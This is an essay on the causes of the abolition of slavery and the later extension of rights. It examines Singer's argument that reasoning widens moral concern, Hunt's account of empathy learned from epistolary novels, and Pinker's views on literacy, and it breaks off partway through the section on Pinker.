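# Reason, empathy and moral stages as explanations of abolition and the extension of rights

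## What an explanation of abolition has to explain

For most of recorded history, most free people took slavery for granted, though enslaved people resisted it and a few isolated writers condemned it. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes an old consensus that slavery was a fact of life or a tolerable evil, which broke down in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. During the nineteenth century, the belief that people have a right against being enslaved became "a nearly worldwide consensus" (Anderson, 2013, *The Social Epistemology of Morality*). Slavery is now a standard example of a wrong, and *Knowledge Versus Understanding* (Bodlović and Kudlek, 2024) counts its fall from acceptance among the indisputable cases of moral progress.

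Scholars disagree about what produced the change. One family of explanations looks for the cause in individual minds. The philosopher Peter Singer credits reasoning, which in his view pushes people to extend moral concern beyond their own group. Others credit empathy, and the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that a person's moral judgment develops through stages in a fixed order. A rival family credits power, group identity and protest. All of them have to deal with a record that runs well past slavery:

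- 1807: Britain outlaws its slave trade.
- 1833: Britain passes the act abolishing slavery in most of its colonies.
- 1865: The United States abolishes slavery by constitutional amendment.
- 1888: Brazil abolishes slavery.
- 1893–1928: New Zealand, the United States (1920) and Britain (1928) give women the vote on equal terms with men.
- 1964–1965: The US Congress passes the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act.
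- 2001–2015: The Netherlands opens marriage to same-sex couples, and by 2015 the whole United States has followed.

According to The New York Review of Books, Philadelphia Quakers led the way in founding the world's first antislavery society in 1775, and Brazil was the last place in the New World where slavery existed. About four generations passed between the society's founding and abolition in Brazil, which is quick for an institution thousands of years old. Every entry in the list is also a legal event. Most changes of heart, unlike laws, have no date, so the record shows when governments acted but not when, or whether, most people had changed their minds.

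### Moral progress and its kinds

Moral progress is a change for the better in a society's moral beliefs, norms or institutions. One person's improvement is not enough. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, give the example of someone who used to see nothing wrong with factory farming and now thinks it horrible, a change few would call moral progress until a substantial proportion of the group had also changed their minds. There is no agreed threshold, though in many of the usual examples more than half the population changed its view, or is supposed to have.

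In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell separate two claims involved in calling a change progress. The descriptive claim is that the change occurred, and the normative claim, a moral judgment, is that it was an improvement. Some philosophers reject such judgments altogether. The relativist Jesse Prinz, whose view is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* entry, thinks a society that gives up slavery has undergone a moral conversion, which looks like progress to the converts because moral values are self-affirming. Others accept the judgment and leave its basis open. Dale Jamieson offers an index of moral progress that includes the abolition of slavery, the extension of liberty and the empowerment of marginalised groups. *What Do We Have to Lose*, a paper on moral technologies, adopts his account partly because it fits several ethical theories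 and does not require a belief in objective moral facts. Prinz and Jamieson could agree on every cause of abolition, so a historian can ask what caused it without taking a side.

The two inquiries do overlap at two points. First, Buchanan and Powell reserve the most robust sense of moral progress for changes that improve people's moral capacities or come about through the use of those capacities. In 212 CE the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to nearly all free adult men in the empire. If he did it to raise taxes and fill the army, as some historians surmise, it was an improvement but not progress in the robust sense. Using that definition to ask whether moral thinking caused abolition would assume part of the answer, so the wider definition is safer for a causal inquiry. Second, Anderson (2023) treats the causal history of a change as evidence about whether it was progress at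 all. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* proposes judging a change of norms by the process that produced it. If a society reached its new norm by learning or discovery, that is some reason to think the norm better than the old one.

Two kinds of progress matter most for the list above. Inclusive progress occurs when beings once treated as outsiders begin to count morally, and the end of chattel slavery is the usual example. Egalitarian progress reduces domination or unequal standing among those who already count, as when a society begins to recognise that women's interests matter as much as men's. Both definitions come from the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, whose 2022 book *A Better Ape* is the main target of Rehren and Blunden's criticism.

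These kinds of moral progress may well have different causes. An account of how people come to care about distant strangers could partly explain why a Manchester shopkeeper signed a petition about Jamaica. It does much less to explain why his grandson accepted that his own wife should vote, since the grandson presumably cared about her already. Gay rights are harder still to classify. Rehren and Blunden list the greater acceptance of gay people as egalitarian progress, while Buchanan and Powell put the acceptance of same-sex relations under "proper demoralization", in which people stop condemning something that was never wrong, such as lending money at interest. Demoralization may work differently from extending concern to someone new. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Moral progress* that it probably depends on detaching an emotion from the behaviour that used to provoke it.

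### Belief, norm and law

"Society turned against slavery" can describe a change in private belief, public norms or law. Private belief is what individuals think is right. A public norm is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe others expect them to. Law is what the state will enforce.

Shared expectations can sustain a norm even among people who privately place no value on it, so changing their opinion of the practice may not change what they do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, studied female genital cutting in Sudan and found that neither campaigns about the harm to health nor arguments about bodily autonomy and equality ended it. Shared expectations about chastity, beauty and parental love kept the practice in place.

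Law can also diverge from belief, as it did with British colonial slavery. Baker (2024) reports in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* that public opinion moved considerably towards the abolitionists during the 1820s, yet abolition became a real prospect only when a new government took office in November 1830. Practice then lagged behind the law. The act took effect in 1834, but it turned enslaved adults into "apprentices", who worked for little or no pay under harsh plantation discipline until public pressure ended the scheme in 1838. Abolitionists called apprenticeship "but another name for slavery", according to Historic England's *Slavery After 1807*.

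The philosopher Anthony Appiah argues that many people thought the slave trade immoral long before Britain abolished it, and that feelings of collective shame and honour finally gave the cause momentum. If he is right, even a correct theory of how people came to believe that slavery was wrong would leave abolition itself unexplained.

### Direct and indirect causes

Reasoning, like empathy, can be a direct or an indirect cause of moral progress. Reasoning is a direct cause if many people change their own beliefs by reasoning, and those changes add up to a change in society. It is an indirect cause if a few people reason their way to a new view, which then spreads by other means. Rehren and Blunden, who draw this distinction, mention prestige, economic or legal pressure, rhetoric and conformity among those means. For example, if a minister reasons that slavery is indefensible, a thousand parishioners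 might sign his petition because they admire him or because their neighbours have signed. Reasoning would then have contributed to their signatures only indirectly, because the parishioners did not reason their way to the view themselves.

Most authors who credit reasoning mean the direct version. The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes many past improvements to "a rise in the quality of everyone's thinking", and Kumar and Campbell expressly leave the influence of prestigious figures out of their model. The reason for preferring the direct version is that people who hold a belief because they appreciate the grounds for it should be slower to drop it when fashions change. An indirect cause can still be indispensable, since without the minister there would be no petition. The two versions need different evidence. Experiments on how ordinary people respond to moral arguments test the direct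 version but provide little evidence about the indirect one, for which biographies of a few dozen campaigners and studies of how ideas spread would be more useful.

An explanation that names a direct cause also has to show how large its effect was. Rehren and Blunden consider a hypothetical case in which moral reasoning was the main cause of 10 per cent of the decline in homophobic attitudes in North America and Western Europe over the past five decades. They think that might be enough to call reasoning an important cause, whereas 1 per cent or half of one per cent might not be. At a minimum, they require that moral change would noticeably slow or stall if nobody reasoned. This standard is loose, but citing a few eloquent converts is not enough to meet it.

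### Five questions for any mechanism

A complete account of how a change in minds produced abolition, or any of the later reforms, would answer five questions:

1. What sets the change off?
2. What happens in a person's mind?
3. In how many people does it happen?
4. How does private change become law?
5. Why does it happen at that time and in that place?

Critics call a psychological account underspecified when it leaves some of these questions unanswered. Kumar and Campbell's theory is a fair test case because Rehren and Blunden consider it the most fully developed of the accounts based on reasoning. In this theory, people first form more accurate beliefs about what members of another group are like or how much harm they suffer. They then use consistency reasoning, revising a moral judgment because it conflicts with their judgment of a relevantly similar case. For example, someone who thinks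 it monstrous to sell an English child but acceptable to sell an African child has to give up one of those judgments after learning that the children don't differ in any way that matters.

The theory has definite answers about the trigger and about the mind, though both are open to challenge. Rehren and Blunden point out that Kumar and Campbell mostly show that people had better access to the facts, not that they learned them. Three decades of the internet have barely changed average levels of scientific knowledge. News of what happened on slave ships might have led people to compare cases, but it might instead have made them feel pity, guilt or outrage, and the outcome in the historical record would look much the same either way.

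The theory is weaker on how many people changed their minds. Reasoning happens inside individuals, so the evidence has to connect learning about the slave trade with coming to think it wrong in the same people, and no such data exist for the eighteenth century. Showing that knowledge and antislavery opinion both spread through a population would not be enough. In a town of a hundred adults, thirty might learn the truth about the trade and thirty might come to think it wrong. If those are different people, the two totals rise together, but nobody has reasoned from the facts to the conclusion. On the step from opinion to law, Kumar and Campbell say of gender equality that cultural, political and legal forces also contributed, and they do not claim to give a thorough explanation.

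Theories that rest on a general human capacity have trouble explaining the timing of abolition. People in ancient Rome could presumably reason and sympathise, yet Rome kept its slaves. Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there was no enduring or successful moral campaign against slavery anywhere before the British one of the 1700s. A capacity that already existed cannot by itself explain why the campaign began then. Something must have changed in how people used that capacity or in what they could achieve with it. Kumar and Campbell answer that people reason well together only when their social and institutional environment allows it. This is plausible, but it means that the environment explains a good part of the change. The philosopher Hanno Sauer goes further in *Moral Teleology*. He doubts that individual psychology changed much over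 the few decades or centuries in which many societies transformed themselves. He locates moral progress in institutions, though he grants that it could hardly last unless individuals followed to some extent.

An underspecified theory may still be true. A theory limited to what happens in a person's mind could be right about that and need other theories to explain the rest, as several of its defenders acknowledge. Rehren and Blunden object to how people use such theories. Kumar and Campbell, among others, advise activists on how to bring about the next reform, and for that purpose it matters a good deal whether laws ever changed because people's minds were changed one at a time.

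## Singer's expanding circle: how reasoning could widen moral concern

The image of moral concern as a widening circle is older than Singer's work. In 1869 the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote in *History of European Morals from Augustus to Charlemagne* that "the benevolent affections" at first embrace only the family. The circle then expands to include a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. Lecky expected moral standards to differ between ages but to show "a unity of tendency", with people of different periods moving the same way from different starting points.

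Charles Darwin wrote something similar two years later in *The Descent of Man*. He thought that as small tribes merge into larger communities, each person should see by the simplest reasoning that he ought to extend his sympathies to the whole nation, including people he has never met. After that, only an artificial barrier keeps those sympathies from reaching people of all nations and races.

In Lecky's version, the circle of moral concern grows because affection spreads. In Darwin's, sympathy spreads, partly through reasoning. Singer (1981) uses Lecky's passage as an epigraph in *The Expanding Circle* but makes reasoning the main cause of the growth. He needs reasoning because, in his account, the motives that evolution supplies fall far short of concern for strangers.

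### The motives people start with

Singer begins with kin altruism, the evolved tendency to help relatives. A person shares on average half of his genes with a child or sibling, a quarter with a niece and an eighth with a first cousin. Risking his life therefore does his genes no harm on balance if it removes an equal risk to two children, four nieces or eight cousins. Genes that lead animals to behave roughly as if they had calculated this tend to survive, so no actual calculation is needed.

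Reciprocal altruism extends help to people who can return it. Singer imagines a stranger who has a 50 per cent chance of drowning unless someone jumps in, at a 5 per cent risk to the rescuer. If the stranger will one day do the same in return, the rescuer has swapped one large risk for two small ones. The arrangement works only if people remember who refused to help and stop helping them, because otherwise the best strategy is to accept rescue and never rescue anyone.

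Some biologists also propose group altruism, a readiness to make sacrifices for fellow members, which could evolve if groups of altruists outlasted other groups. This idea is more controversial. Selfish outsiders could join such a group, enjoy its benefits and outbreed the altruists, so Singer concludes that group altruism would work best when members are hostile to outsiders.

Evolution can favour real concern for others, so none of this makes people secretly selfish. Suppose a sabre-toothed cat attacks two early humans. If both run, it catches one of them. If both stand and fight, they drive it off nine times out of ten. Each would do better to run whatever the other did, so two egoists would both run and one would die. People who genuinely care about each other make better hunting partners, and anyone who can recognise such people will prefer their company.

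That concern comes in degrees, however. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick listed the duties of kindness as his contemporaries understood them: close family first, then other relatives, friends and benefactors, neighbours and fellow countrymen, and people of one's own race before the rest. Singer points out that this list closely fits the biology. A slaveholder could have accepted all of it, and could have loved his children, repaid his debts and died for his country, without these motives making him care about a captive from another continent.

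### From "me" to "us" to everyone

The next step depends on language. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without explaining itself. In Singer's example, a woman takes nuts that another member of her tribe has gathered but lets nobody take hers, and the others can ask her why the two cases differ. "Because it benefits me" will not satisfy them, since each could say the same and the rest would have no reason to agree.

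She might say instead that a great warrior deserves a larger share. This is probably self-serving, but it commits her to giving as many nuts to anyone who fights as well as she does, and to accepting fewer when her own skill declines. Singer uses the term disinterestedness for the requirement that the whole group could accept a justification, whoever gains from it. Even an insincere speaker has to meet this requirement, and others can then hold her to what she said.

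For a long time, he supposes, groups settled such disputes by custom. Customs formally apply to everyone, but they can still oppress whole classes of people, such as women or the poor. People begin to question their customs when they notice that other societies have different ones. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. He also asked some Indians, who did eat theirs, what he would have to pay them to burn the bodies instead. Both groups were appalled. One response to such stories is that everybody should follow local custom. Socrates instead looked for reasons that did not depend on custom.

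Nothing in the argument so far protects outsiders. Members of a tribe can agree on a rule that is fair among themselves but puts the burden on foreigners. Leviticus, for example, forbids Israelites to make a fellow Israelite work as a slave but permits them to buy slaves from the surrounding nations. Singer remarks that one could recommend this code disinterestedly to Israelites, but hardly to Canaanites. He admits that the need to justify oneself in public might even work against fairness to outsiders, because the listeners gain from ignoring outsiders' interests.

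Singer argues that people who reject "because it benefits me" as a justification have accepted the general principle that who gains from an act does not by itself make it right. "Because it benefits my society" is the same kind of reason. Someone who rejects the first but accepts the second is inconsistent, unless he can say what makes his society special apart from being his. Singer thinks people will not accept this inconsistency, "insofar as they do reason". He later applied the same argument to citizenship. Earlier thinkers felt strongly that people owe more to those of their own race or religion, but contemporary ethicists no longer find this obvious. Singer (2004) concludes that strong feelings about fellow citizens likewise cannot settle whether people owe them more.

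If people carry the argument through, they arrive at the principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives similar interests equal weight, whoever has them. Because people have different interests, equal consideration can lead to different treatment. The principle covers any creature that can suffer, so animals are an obvious test of how far people will follow it.

One of Singer's two historical illustrations concerns inheritance by foreigners. In many parts of Europe, foreigners could not inherit property, and if a German who owned land in France died, the state took it. The French National Assembly abolished the rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon limited the right to inherit to foreigners whose own countries reciprocated, and France dropped that restriction in 1819. Singer thinks collective reasoning contributed to these changes. The dates fit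 his account, but they would also fit a government that wanted foreign investment.

Singer's other example comes closer to showing the mechanism. In *An American Dilemma* (1944), the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal described how white Americans' racial attitudes came under strain before the civil rights movement. When people challenged one another's values at the dinner table and in public debate, they kept appealing to principles about all human beings, because everyone claimed to share those principles. Myrdal thought that education, mobility and open discussion made it harder to keep contradictory values apart. He described the direction of change but did not measure how many people changed their minds.

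### The escalator of reason

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that leads "upward and out of sight", because people who start to reason cannot decide in advance where it will take them. They may reason only to get along with their neighbours, yet they can end up with a principle that also covers foreigners.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes once came across a copy of Euclid open at the 47th theorem and swore that it was impossible. He read the proof, which depended on an earlier theorem, then read that theorem's proof, and so on back to axioms he could not deny. After an hour or so he believed the theorem, though he had not wanted to, because he could not find a step to reject.

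Singer's second example shows how a useful ability can develop beyond its original use. Baboons reportedly keep away from a thicket if four hunters go in and three come out, but lose track with larger numbers. Counting a little better must have helped early humans survive. People who count will in time add, subtract and divide, and some of their descendants will discover irrational numbers, even though these don't help them survive. Natural selection explains why people can count, but explaining the later mathematics also requires the logic of numbers. Singer thinks ethics may have developed in the same way, from a practice of settling quarrels within a tribe to principles that nobody in the tribe had in mind. Pinker later used the same image in explaining the decline of violence.

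The comparison with Euclid makes the ethical argument look more conclusive than it is. Hobbes had nothing to gain from the theorem being false, and he saw no way to deny the axioms. A person whose income depends on slavery has a strong motive to look for a premise to reject and can usually find one.

### A slaveholder asked for the difference

A Virginia planter of the 1790s might hear that corsairs from Algiers have enslaved American sailors, and say that it would be a crime for them to enslave him. If a visitor asked him what the relevant difference is between him and the people he owns, the planter could give several answers.

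- **"They are not my people."** The corsair can say the same about him. If this justifies what the planter does, it also justifies what he condemns.
- **"They are black."** The visitor asks why colour should matter, when the corsair could as easily choose religion. The planter needs some further fact that connects skin colour with being fit to be owned.
- **"They are less intelligent."** This at least looks like a reason. It is false as a claim about Africans, and even if it were true, it would permit a clever neighbour to enslave the planter's slower cousins. Nor does a person have to be clever to suffer from a whipping or the sale of a child.
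- **"Without slavery everyone would be poorer."** Now he is appealing to the general interest, so he has to count the enslaved among "everyone". What they lose is much greater than what the buyers of cheap tobacco gain.
- **"Scripture permits it."** He is no longer appealing to anybody's interests. A visitor who shares his faith can dispute the reading or quote the golden rule. One who does not will ask why the text has authority.

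The planter can reject the argument at several points. His most consistent option is to withdraw his complaint and say that the Algerians would do him no wrong and he would merely be unlucky. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, concedes that showing an opponent's views to be incoherent only gives him a choice. Somebody who condemns racism but disregards the interests of animals could restore consistency by deciding that racism is not wrong. Most people would find that unpalatable, but it is logically permissible.

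The planter would probably stick to the claim about intelligence more often. Myrdal observed that false beliefs make good rationalisations, and that people could hold them more easily when education was scarce. The planter might also refuse to discuss the matter. Singer's argument starts from the need to justify oneself to one's group, but the planter's group consists largely of other planters, so he does not have to answer the people with the most reason to reject his justification.

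Finally, he can accept the conclusion and carry on as before. Singer mentions Robert E. Lee, who had publicly stated moral doubts about slavery but still led the Confederate army out of loyalty to Virginia. Lee's case shows that the argument needs a theory of motivation as well as reasoning.

### Why anyone acts on the conclusion

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume called reason "the slave of the passions". He thought it could show people how to get what they want but could not give them new wants. If he was right, only people who already care about strangers will help them. Singer agrees that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act, but he thinks using a tool can change what a person wants. People built cars for transport and then found they enjoyed going for a drive. Similarly, people begin to reason impartially to defend their conduct to others, and some come to prefer acting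 on their conclusions.

Reasoning could widen moral concern because people want to be consistent. The psychologist Leon Festinger called the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance, and compared it to hunger because a person who feels it tries to get rid of it. He also recognised that there are several ways to do so. A slaveholder could free a slave, but it is much easier to adopt an implausible belief about Africans or lose interest in the subject.

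A determined hypocrite might feel no dissonance, because he could make self-interest his real principle and use moral language only to impress people. Singer replies that most people would be miserable living this way. They would have to deceive their friends and stay constantly on guard, and a life spent pursuing one's own pleasure tends to disappoint. He also says that most people have too much natural sympathy for others to choose such a life.

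This reply brings feeling back into the account, as does Singer's own writing. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books observed that when Singer describes cruel experiments on monkeys or women's untreated childbirth injuries, "he acts on our emotions", all the more effectively because his style is calm. His theory therefore differs from theories of empathy mainly over what widens the circle, and much less over whether people need feelings to act.

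The Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck held that altruistic feeling itself had spread as communities grew from villages into nations. Singer accepts that larger communities helped, but thinks feeling cannot be the whole cause. He argues that natural selection should have eliminated a general benevolence towards strangers who give nothing back, but could hardly eliminate reasoning, which people need to find food and avoid danger. If the ability to reason brings with it an understanding of why strangers matter, wider concern can survive with it.

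This argument is ingenious, but it explains why people would still understand that a stranger's pain matters better than it explains why they would be moved to act. Selection could preserve the understanding while leaving little of the motive. Singer's evidence from British blood donation fits that possibility. When he wrote, more than a million people a year gave blood without payment to patients they would never meet, and fewer than 2 per cent of the donors in one large survey gave self-interested reasons. Altruism towards strangers plainly exists, but 94 per cent of people did not give blood, and Singer doubts that they reasoned any worse than the donors.

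### Does impartiality require equal weight?

The main philosophical objection, which concerns the argument's last step, is that a principle can be impartial without giving everyone's interests equal weight. The warrior's claim to extra nuts was disinterested, and it gave her more than the others. "Parents should put their own children first" is also impartial if the speaker allows other parents to do the same. Singer accepts that ethical systems everywhere recognise such special obligations. But a patriot can then say that every nation should put its own people first. He claims no privilege that he denies to foreigners, so he can reject "because it benefits me" and keep "because it benefits us". A slaveholder could even hold that any people may enslave the outsiders it captures.

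In 1981 Singer replied by asking what supports the patriot's rule. The patriot might say that everyone does better when nations look after their own. He is then already counting everyone's interests, so his rule must be judged by how well it serves them. Favouring one's own children may well pass this test, since families usually look after children better than officials do, but a general licence to enslave captives fails badly. If the patriot simply likes his rule, his liking is one preference to weigh among many. If he says instead that the rule is true regardless of anyone's interests, he must explain what kind of fact this could be and how people know it. Singer drew on the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought such facts would be unlike anything else in the universe. Singer argued that, with the alternatives ruled out, equal consideration of interests was the only rational basis left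 for ethics.

In the afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer withdraws this argument. The statement that my interests are one set among many describes the world, but the statement that they are no more important than anyone else's is a moral claim. If moral claims cannot be true, this one is just another preference. He also now accepts that someone could think it always wrong to push a stranger to his death, even if following that rule meant her own death. She would not be treating herself as special, but she would still be rejecting the view that the right act is whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences.

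Singer's better reply is to treat equal weight for everyone's good as an axiom instead of deriving it from impartiality. Sidgwick had proposed, as a self-evident axiom, that each person is bound to regard anyone else's good as much as his own, unless it is smaller or less certain. Singer was once reluctant to believe in such moral truths, but by 2011 Derek Parfit had made him more open to them. Parfit argued that since there are truths about what people have reason to believe, truths about what they have reason to do should not seem so strange. Baertschi (2016), in *L'impartialité et le point de vue moral*, also describes impartiality as something like an axiom for Singer. But an axiom gives Singer little to say to a patriot who considers it carefully and doesn't find it evident.

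The truth of the axiom would not explain why anybody freed a slave, either. Parfit holds that a person can have a reason to act and feel no inclination to do so, and Singer agrees. Singer therefore still needs the desire for consistency to explain the history.

The objection weakens Singer's ethics more than his explanation of abolition. A slave loses so much that slavery is wrong even if his interests count for less than other people's, as long as they count substantially. A man who ranked his own countrymen first could still reach that conclusion. Equal weight matters more for egalitarian progress, such as votes for women.

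### The afterword and the new moral psychology

The afterword also discusses thirty years of psychological research, some of which supports Singer's starting point that morality has roots older than reasoning. Capuchin monkeys that willingly work for food pellets will often refuse them after seeing a neighbour get a grape for the same task. After watching one puppet return a ball and another run off with it, five-month-old babies choose the puppet that returned it.

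The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's findings are harder to reconcile with Singer's account. Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. Most said it was wrong, citing birth defects or emotional damage. When reminded that the story ruled these out, they kept to their verdict, even after running out of reasons. Haidt concludes that people usually judge by quick intuition and supply the reasoning afterwards. If most people judge slavery the same way, reasoning widens few people's moral concern very far.

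Singer answers with brain-imaging experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it, though this would also kill one person and save five. Greene predicted, and the scans confirmed, that the thought of harming someone at close quarters would produce more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. The minority who approved of pushing showed more activity in areas associated with deliberate thought. Singer infers that the reluctance to push evolved when all violence happened at close range, that this origin gives it no moral authority, and that some people can overcome it by reasoning.

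He acknowledges that critics have questioned the validity of these results. Even if they hold, they concern a minority of people judging an imaginary case, and they do not show that this minority persuaded anyone else. The afterword also cites the psychologist Paul Bloom on race. Babies prefer faces of the most familiar race by the age of three months, yet people now widely reject discrimination like that practised under apartheid, and Bloom infers that reasoning must have helped to overcome the early bias. Perhaps it did, but laws, protest and new social norms could also have changed adults' opinions. Experiments on whether arguments change people's beliefs would be better evidence.

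### A tendency with no timetable

Singer's claim is weaker than a law of history, although his image of an escalator that is hard to get off before the top sometimes suggests one. He calls history "a chronicle of accidents" as far as the appearance and success of people like Socrates are concerned, but adds that where reasoning flourishes, progress in the long run is no accident, unless opposing forces crush it. He compares the process to biological evolution, in which many generations may pass without change before a successful mutation spreads. This is a tendency in Lecky's sense, because it has a direction but no set speed and may never reach its end.

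Singer's broadest evidence is that Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Indian and Stoic teachers all arrived at some version of treating others as one would wish to be treated. That would be surprising if ethics only meant helping relatives, allies and fellow tribesmen. It is good evidence that thoughtful people in very different societies can reach an impartial principle, but poor evidence that their societies will act on it. The Stoic Marcus Aurelius argued that shared reason makes all human beings fellow citizens, but he ruled a slave society. Some sixteen centuries passed between his death and Britain's campaign against the slave trade, and the Atlantic trade grew up in the last three of them. If a tendency to widen moral concern can stall or reverse for so long, it is compatible with almost any historical record, unless the theory also specifies what holds it back.

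Of the five questions a complete explanation has to answer, Singer's book deals best with what happens in a person's mind. People who have to justify themselves notice that their justification covers more cases than they intended, and they dislike the inconsistency. Singer also partly explains what sets this off, pointing to contact with other customs and open discussion.

Singer doesn't say how many people go through this process, and he describes it in two ways. In one, an outstanding thinker breaks through the limits of custom and later generations inherit the result, which would make reasoning an indirect cause for nearly everyone else. In the other, taken from Myrdal, ordinary people argue one another out of their contradictions, so reasoning is a direct cause. Apart from cases like the French inheritance law, the book has little on how a change of mind becomes a change in the law, and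 it doesn't explain why abolition happened when it did.

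## Empathy, novels and abstract thinking: Hunt and Pinker

Unlike Singer, the historian Lynn Hunt (2007), in *Inventing Human Rights*, puts feeling before reasoning and ties the widening of moral concern to the eighteenth century. In the American Declaration of Independence of 1776, Thomas Jefferson called it self-evident that all men are created equal. Hunt begins by asking why anyone needed to declare this if it was so obvious, and why so few people had noticed it before.

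Hunt argues that Jefferson's readers did not need an argument for his claim because it matched something they already felt, and that this feeling was fairly new. They had come to see other people as separate individuals who could judge for themselves and whose inner lives resembled their own. Hunt calls the ability to see this resemblance empathy. She mostly means imagining that a stranger thinks and feels as one does, though the people she describes often shared the stranger's feelings too. She thinks nearly everyone is born with this ability but learns from their culture how far to extend it.

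### Learning to feel from novels

Hunt thinks many eighteenth-century Europeans extended their empathy by reading novels written as letters. She concentrates on three. In Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), a servant resists her employer's attempts to seduce her. In his *Clarissa* (1747–48), a young woman escapes a suitor she loathes by running away with another man, who later drugs and rapes her, and she dies. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie* (1761), the heroine gives up the tutor she loves to marry the man her father chose.

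None of these books has a narrator between the reader and the characters. When Pamela writes to her mother that her master has kissed her and shut the door, the reader learns of it as her mother does. A theatre audience would have to infer her thoughts from her words and actions, but a reader can follow them for hundreds of pages. Since many of the characters write letters, the reader finds that a maid thinks and feels as much as a gentleman does.

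Julie's death deeply upset readers. One told Rousseau that he was past weeping and was "shrieking, howling like an animal". A retired officer wrote that he would gladly have died at that moment, and the future publisher Charles-Joseph Panckoucke said he had felt the purity of Julie's emotions pass through his own heart. All three were men who identified with a woman. The number of new novels appearing in France also grew, from 8 in 1701 to 52 in 1750 and 112 in 1789.

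Many clergymen thought novels would teach the young to ignore their parents. The Scottish jurist Lord Kames disagreed. In 1762 he described a kind of waking dream in which the reader seems to witness events in person, and he thought this experience moved people to generous acts. Jefferson wrote much the same in 1771, when a relative by marriage asked him for a reading list. He recommended Richardson and Rousseau, and thought fiction did more than history to make people want to be good.

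In Hunt's theory, novels first changed how readers felt about strangers, and this change then led them to accept new ideas about rights. The letters to Rousseau support the first step, at least for the sort of reader who writes to authors. The evidence for the second is largely that all three novels came out shortly before the phrase "rights of man" caught on in France, where one newsletter was treating it as familiar by 1763. Hunt concedes that the effect is not easy to prove or measure, and that French peasants, as much as 80 per cent of the population, seldom read novels. That matters little if only a few hundred politicians had to feel differently, but in that case novels influenced almost everyone else only indirectly.

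Her account of judicial torture comes closer to showing one person's mind changing. In 1762 a court in Toulouse had Jean Calas, a Protestant, tortured and broken on the wheel for supposedly murdering his son. Voltaire took up the case within months, but he was angry about the judges' religious bigotry. He did not condemn judicial torture until 1766, when he wrote that natural compassion makes everyone detest it. The facts of the case were the same, so his reaction must have changed. But in between he had read Cesare Beccaria's *Essay on Crimes and Punishments* (1764), which makes arguments as well as appealing to feeling. Voltaire's friend Frederick the Great had already abolished judicial torture in Prussia in 1754, seven years before Rousseau's *Julie* was published.

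The exclusion of women is a bigger problem for the theory. If identifying with fictional characters led readers to grant rights to people like those characters, women should have been among the first to gain them. Instead, the French revolutionaries gave equal rights to Jews in 1791 and abolished slavery in 1794 while refusing women political rights. Hunt explains that people still saw women as dependents of their fathers or husbands and therefore as unfit for political independence. This is believable, but it means that readers could share all of Clarissa's emotions and still believe that women were unfit for political independence. Similarly, Jefferson called the slave trade a violation of the "human rights" of Africans in 1806 but continued to own their descendants.

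### Equiano and Stowe

A reviewer in the London Review of Books noted that Hunt had not chosen the fiction that dealt most directly with injustice, such as Voltaire's *Candide*, in which a mutilated slave in Surinam tells Candide that his missing hand and leg are the price of Europe's sugar. Antislavery writing is a fairer test of Hunt's idea, because it is meant to make readers feel for the people whose rights are in question.

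Early abolitionists encouraged freed slaves to write their life stories like novels, sometimes with fictional additions. The best known of these autobiographies is *The Interesting Narrative of the Life of Olaudah Equiano*, published in London in 1789. Equiano tells of kidnappers who seized him and his sister as children, of their separation, and of the stench and terror below deck on a slave ship. (A baptismal record and a naval muster roll give his birthplace as South Carolina, so historians dispute whether he made that voyage.) As with Pamela, the reader follows a frightened person's thoughts and feelings before having much chance to consider what kind of person it is.

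But Equiano also argues. After recalling how buyers in Barbados split up a group of brothers, he asks the "nominal Christians" whether they learned this from a God who told them to treat others as they would wish to be treated. The story appeals to readers' feelings, and with the question he demands consistency in a way Singer would recognise. Later he adds that selling manufactured goods to Africa would make Britain rich. A reader who finished the book opposed to the slave trade might have been moved by any or all of these.

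Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) appeals more openly to feelings readers already have. Eliza, an enslaved woman, runs away with her small son after her owner sells him. Stowe interrupts the story to ask mothers reading the book how fast they could walk if a trader were coming to take their own child in the morning. Americans bought about 300,000 copies in the first year.

Neither book can have started the movement it supported. Campaigners had founded the London abolition society two years before Equiano published, and Britain had passed its abolition act nineteen years before Stowe did. Existing opponents of slavery helped to produce and distribute such books, so a large readership was partly a result of antislavery feeling. Stowe's ending also shows how limited that feeling could be. She sends several of her freed characters to Liberia, and a reader could cry over Eliza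 without wanting her as a neighbour or fellow citizen.

### Pinker: literacy first, then abstract thinking

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker draws on Hunt but considers a wider range of causes. He thinks the growth of writing and literacy is the best candidate for the outside change that set off the humanitarian reforms of the eighteenth century. Reading puts someone else's thoughts in one's head for a while, and Pinker suspects that the habit of taking up other viewpoints carries over to real people. He prefers this explanation to rising wealth because most people's incomes grew only later. Cities and travel had a similar effect, and they also exposed local customs to criticism from people who did not share them. Here Pinker takes up Singer's idea of the "escalator of reason".

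Pinker's preferred ideal is that people should not kill their neighbours even if they don't love them, since he does not expect people to love everybody. On this view, taking another person's perspective draws attention to that person's group, and reasoning produces a rule that still holds after the sympathy fades.

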